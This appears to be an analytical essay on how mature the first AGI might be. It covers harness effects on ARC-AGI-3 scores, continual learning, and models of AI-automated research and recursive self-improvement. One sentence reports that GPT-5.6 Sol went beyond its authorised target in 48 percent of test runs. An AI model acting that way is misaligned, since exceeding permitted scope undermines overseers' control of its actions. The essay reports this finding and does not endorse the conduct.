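GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games came from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context, the material available to it as it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each test at several levels of reasoning effort.

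| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent, $26,098 | 98.6 percent, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8 percent, $40,705 | 99.9 percent, $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 percent, $48,090 | 98.4 percent, $19,285 |
| None | 35.2 percent, $49,791 | 96.7 percent, $23,457 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why context matters so much. The company's engineers examined attempts by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public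 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so the model could already solve nearly all the games, but the standard harness prevented it from doing so. At maximum effort, its score fell 36 points without OpenAI's context management. It fell only two points when reasoning was turned off and the context management was kept.

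Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, so the difference does not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, between 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, mixes the two harnesses. Sol's 7.8 percent should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent. The results also do not show that Astra has a lasting memory, because it only had to remember what happened within one game.

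ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is demanding, because the harness erases the model's thoughts between moves, while a person keeps theirs. But somebody has to write suitable software for each kind of work, and until then a very capable model may perform badly. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the published 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. If this vendor's result is sound, Opus 5 was already able to solve the games when ARC Prize gave it the lower score. A developer could similarly have an AGI for months without knowing it, then find that it is much more capable after changing two settings.

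### Learning on the job

METR compares the models it evaluates to a new employee or a freelancer, someone skilled who knows nothing about the project. A human employee learns the project over a few months. Current models have no reliable way to do this, which is why Hassabis lists continual learning among the unsolved problems. They can keep notes, but each new session starts from the same parameters.

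Second Thoughts uses radiology to illustrate the difficulty. Eleven years after a breakthrough in image recognition, AI had made little difference to radiologists' employment. A practitioner quoted in the post explains that much of the job is communicating with physicians, and that working relationships and data differ between hospitals. A general system could in principle learn all this in each hospital, as people do, but it would need time there.

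Some judgment takes even longer to acquire. Knight Lee's *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (2024) argues that the only way to test long-term wisdom is to let a system make a decision and wait years for the result. Human judgment evolved this way over hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than developers have. A commenter replied that people mostly learn wisdom from other people's successes and failures, and that an AGI could study far more of those than any person could. Lee accepted the point but thought such learning levels off, because people mostly pass on surprising stories and leave out awkward details.

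In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick describes asking the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue. A faster model could have done this sooner, but Mollick would still need a year to find out whether the plan works.

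### Whether an AGI could repair itself

An extremely inefficient first AGI might not stay that way for long. If it needs vastly more computing than a human brain, some of that computing is probably wasted, and a system as good as an expert engineer could itself look for the waste. Some people expect the easy savings to take only hours or days.

This is more plausible for some improvements than for others. A new learning algorithm needs experiments and then a new training run, which can take months. An engineer can change the harness or the code that runs the model without retraining the model, and can test the change the same day. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that such changes can greatly improve performance.

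But developers already employ experts to look for both kinds of improvement, and costs still don't collapse within days, so one more expert would make little difference. Thousands might, but a very inefficient AGI can't run in thousands of copies. A modestly inefficient AGI could run more copies and improve itself faster, though it would also have less to gain.

Today's agents are poor at this work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. A system would have to do much better to qualify as an AGI. But if this is one of the last skills to reach human level, the first AGI will barely match the engineers who have already been improving the same code for years. The threefold saving on Astra took 11 weeks, with a large staff and heavy use of agents, so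 savings of that size seem more likely to take weeks or months than hours.

A more fundamental objection to calling a newly trained AGI immature is that it may be able to learn what it lacks. Employers consider university graduates ready to hire, though they know little about any particular job, because they can learn. Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like system would be mature in this sense, since it could pick up an unfamiliar subject in a day. An AGI that could learn each job without further work by its developer would have high readiness even if it began with no experience.

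GPT-6 Astra already learns quickly under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's context management, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But these games have fixed rules and respond to every move immediately, while outside such games even a quick learner has to wait for results.

More computing or better software can fix high prices, slow answers, a shortage of copies, a poor harness and many errors on tasks that a program can score. Showing that a system is reliable is harder to speed up. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Many copies could complete those in an afternoon, but the results apply to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both. Success with one version also may not carry over to the next.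 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 percent of the time. Safety concerns then led the company to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Experience of slow processes is the hardest kind to gain quickly. A thousand copies of an AGI could each start a business on the same day and compare results a year later. They would then know far more than any one founder about a company's first year, but they would have no first-hand knowledge of later years.

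## How AI systems that do AI research would change the steps

The calculations so far assume that a developer's technology improves at a steady rate. If AI systems take over much of the research, that rate may rise, because each better system speeds up work on the next. More progress would then happen during each training run, and the first AGI could exceed the threshold by more, unless runs shortened at the same rate.

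*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI helps to find more efficient algorithms, which in turn make the next AI more capable. The paper calls the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated researchers improve. But even a one-time but lasting speed-up would change the size of the steps.

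### A fivefold speed-up in research

Suppose a developer trains one model at a time, in six-month runs, and tests only the finished models. At the recent pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each model scores 7.5 points higher than the last. The first model to pass a given threshold could therefore exceed it by at most 7.5 points.

If AI makes research five times as fast, overall progress speeds up less than fivefold, because part of it comes from extra hardware. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, as assumed earlier, algorithms contribute about 6.6 of the 15 points and compute contributes 8.4. The faster research raises the algorithms' contribution to about 33 points and the total to about 41.5.

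| Research speed | Progress per year | Length of each run | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 points | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| Five times as fast | 41.5 points | 6 months | 21 points |
| Five times as fast | 41.5 points | 2 months | 7 points |

With six-month training runs, each step would be larger than the whole gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two-month runs would bring the steps back to roughly their present size. On the same chips, a two-month run would use a third as much compute, which lowers a model's score by about 6.6 points. The developer would lose these points only once, when it switches to shorter runs, because later runs would be equally short.

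The change from long runs to short ones is riskier. The first two-month run would include all the research done during the last six-month run, so its model would still score about 14 points more than its predecessor. A developer that shortens its runs only after research has sped up therefore takes at least one more large step.

A developer whose AI systems sped up its research would have a good reason to shorten its training runs. By the earlier reasoning, a fivefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would cut the longest worthwhile run from 8.6 months to about two. Developers that already release a model every eight weeks have less to change. If they kept to that schedule, their largest margin would rise from 2.3 to 6.4 points.

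### The condition for continued acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They assume that the number of chips then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

They begin with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite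 after eight months.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson measure the *returns to software research*, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last, and if *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 percent more.

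Progress can still be fast below the boundary. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from hardware and software combined.

Past research on image recognition gives a median estimate of 1.4 for *r*, and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise this to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and for entirely new abilities, though each adjustment, of up to a factor of two, is little more than a guess. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. They put the probability of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at 30 to 60 percent.

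### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, and experiments already take up much of developers' compute. Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to get more from limited compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, design them more carefully, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs few experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model.

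These savings might not last. As the best models become more capable, useful experiments may have to become larger. Researchers have also been able to search for new algorithms at a new scale each time computers got bigger. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, where they may already have found the easy improvements.

The speed-up from automated research depends heavily on how well research labour can replace compute. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. A fivefold speed-up on the same chips then takes 25 times as much labour, which automated researchers might well supply. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips are already fully used, extra labour doesn't speed up progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the actual relationship between labour and compute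 from changes in their relative prices. Both economists later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments can find the best algorithms

The limit on experiments would matter less if small ones could reveal the most important improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that historically they could not. He separates improvements that help at every scale from those that need a lot of compute to show their value. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, is an example of the second kind. When it appeared in 2019, it seemed to offer little because researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem. Much larger models later relied on it.

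Josephson's team at the University of Chicago also tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at every scale together had the same effect as 3.5 times as much training compute. Published estimates put the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson suggests that improvements whose benefit depends on scale may account for about 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

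Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with Daniel Eth, disagrees because he thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithms kept improving while few groups could afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. He thinks developers need plenty of medium-sized runs, though not constant frontier runs.

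His own experiments are weak evidence for this, because they used only one model size and so can't show how a gain changes with scale. They also left out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support him better, because they found that small-scale gains explain little of the total. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected to have more compute every year and so had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount, which could also explain that pattern.

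This dispute also affects how much warning a developer would get. If automated researchers need large experiments, they will keep training fairly large models, which the developer can test for general intelligence. If small experiments are enough, research could advance fastest, but it could also go on for months without a new large model. The next large run would then combine all the improvements at once, so the step could also be largest in this case.

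Automated research could also produce algorithms that are useful only with more hardware. In an extreme example from the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality to 400 doesn't change capability while compute stays at 100. But if compute then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000, compared with 20,000 if the algorithms had not improved. Similarly, a large delivery of chips could allow months of research to take effect in a single training run.

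### The time needed for training

Each new generation of AI might need months of training, even if automated researchers found improvements quickly. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the improvements to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can make its runs a third as long and still train with ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months.

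The need to retrain models from scratch may slow the acceleration only modestly. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, starts from a rough central estimate that software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles (an *r* of 1.25). Retraining raises the number to six, because one doubling is used to halve the length of the training run. In a much more explosive case, in which the pace would double after a single doubling of software, retraining raises the number to two.

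This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The note also models a sudden transition, in which full automation arrives while training runs are still long. The table gives the months from full automation until capability becomes infinite in the model, though real systems would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
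|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Long training runs therefore delay the acceleration, which gives people more time to react, but they also let more research accumulate between finished models. A developer whose runs last 100 days when automation arrives would take longer to reach a given level of ability, and would get there in bigger steps.

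Forethought calls the note rough, and its results depend on whether developers can spread training over enough chips. If some training has to happen in sequence, runs can't keep getting shorter, and retraining would slow progress by much more than the figures in the table.

### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic publishes the most direct figure for AI's share of AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely on more than 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it works fully autonomously.

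These figures are the company's own and are based on internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders may eventually be able to check them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, at least 80 percent of the work would have to take no time. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it. However, these speed-up calculations leave out the help that Claude gives people with the remaining work and any useful projects that nobody would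 otherwise have attempted.

Most estimates of the speed-up come from the people using the tools. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high.

AI agents have done some useful research without help, but only on a small scale. In NanoGPT, a public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In long attempts in mid-2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variations in the timing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training measurably faster. Assuming that human experts cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, they were still better value than the agents for budgets above a threshold of about $3,000 at most.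 Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, although a better setup would probably have wasted less. Agents may contribute more when they work alongside people.

Cunningham and colleagues combine several estimates to test whether acceleration is already self-sustaining. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so efficiency grows in proportion to effort. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5).

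Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if Claude's contribution went from nothing to a fourfold speed-up over that range, each point added only 9 percent, or 4 percent if the speed-up was twofold. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is probably getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once post-training is included. If research effort still triples, the required gain falls from 15 to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent figure. That figure is also an average, so recent gains could have been larger. If the speed-up rose from twofold to fourfold over the last five points, each of those points added 15 percent.

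The broad index showed no obvious acceleration by September 2026. If research had been twice as fast throughout the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score should have risen by about 23 points, but it rose by 17. The index would show a speedup late, because finished models depend on research from some months earlier. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerating. The success rates OpenAI reported for its agents in October are more recent, but they don't measure how much faster its research has become.

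### Automation before and after the AGI threshold

Faster research can increase the first AGI's margin over the threshold only if the speed-up comes before that AGI. A system that could replace every remote researcher at an AI company might already count as an AGI. The acceleration Eth and Davidson describe would then begin with the first AGI, which could be barely above the threshold and very expensive. They acknowledge that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later systems might improve very quickly, but the first AGI would still have been immature when it arrived.

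Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. Models could then speed up much of AI research before the first AGI arrives, while they still lack something an AGI needs, such as long-term memory.

In the earlier example of ten abilities that each gain one point a month, the weakest reaches human level in month 45, when the strongest stands at 145. Suppose that from month 30 automation makes the other nine improve five times as fast but doesn't help the weakest. The first AGI still arrives in month 45, but its strongest ability is at 205 instead of 145, and its average score is about 176 instead of 122.5. If the automated researchers could also speed up the weakest ability, the AGI would arrive sooner, and its other abilities would exceed human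 level by less than in the previous case.

A speed-up could also end before it has much effect. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent. Even if it needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would surge and then slow down until somebody improved the other process.

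If developers keep their training runs short, automation would probably improve readiness more than margin. Automated researchers could make a new AGI ready for work sooner by reducing the cost of running it and repairing faults that a program can detect. They would help less with abilities that take a long time to test, such as running a business.

A mature first AGI therefore becomes more likely if AI speeds up research several-fold before the last necessary ability reaches human level, and training runs or tests don't speed up to match. Neither condition had clearly been met by late 2026. A developer can address the second by testing checkpoints. Even at 41.5 points a year, quick, reliable weekly tests would keep the margin below one point.
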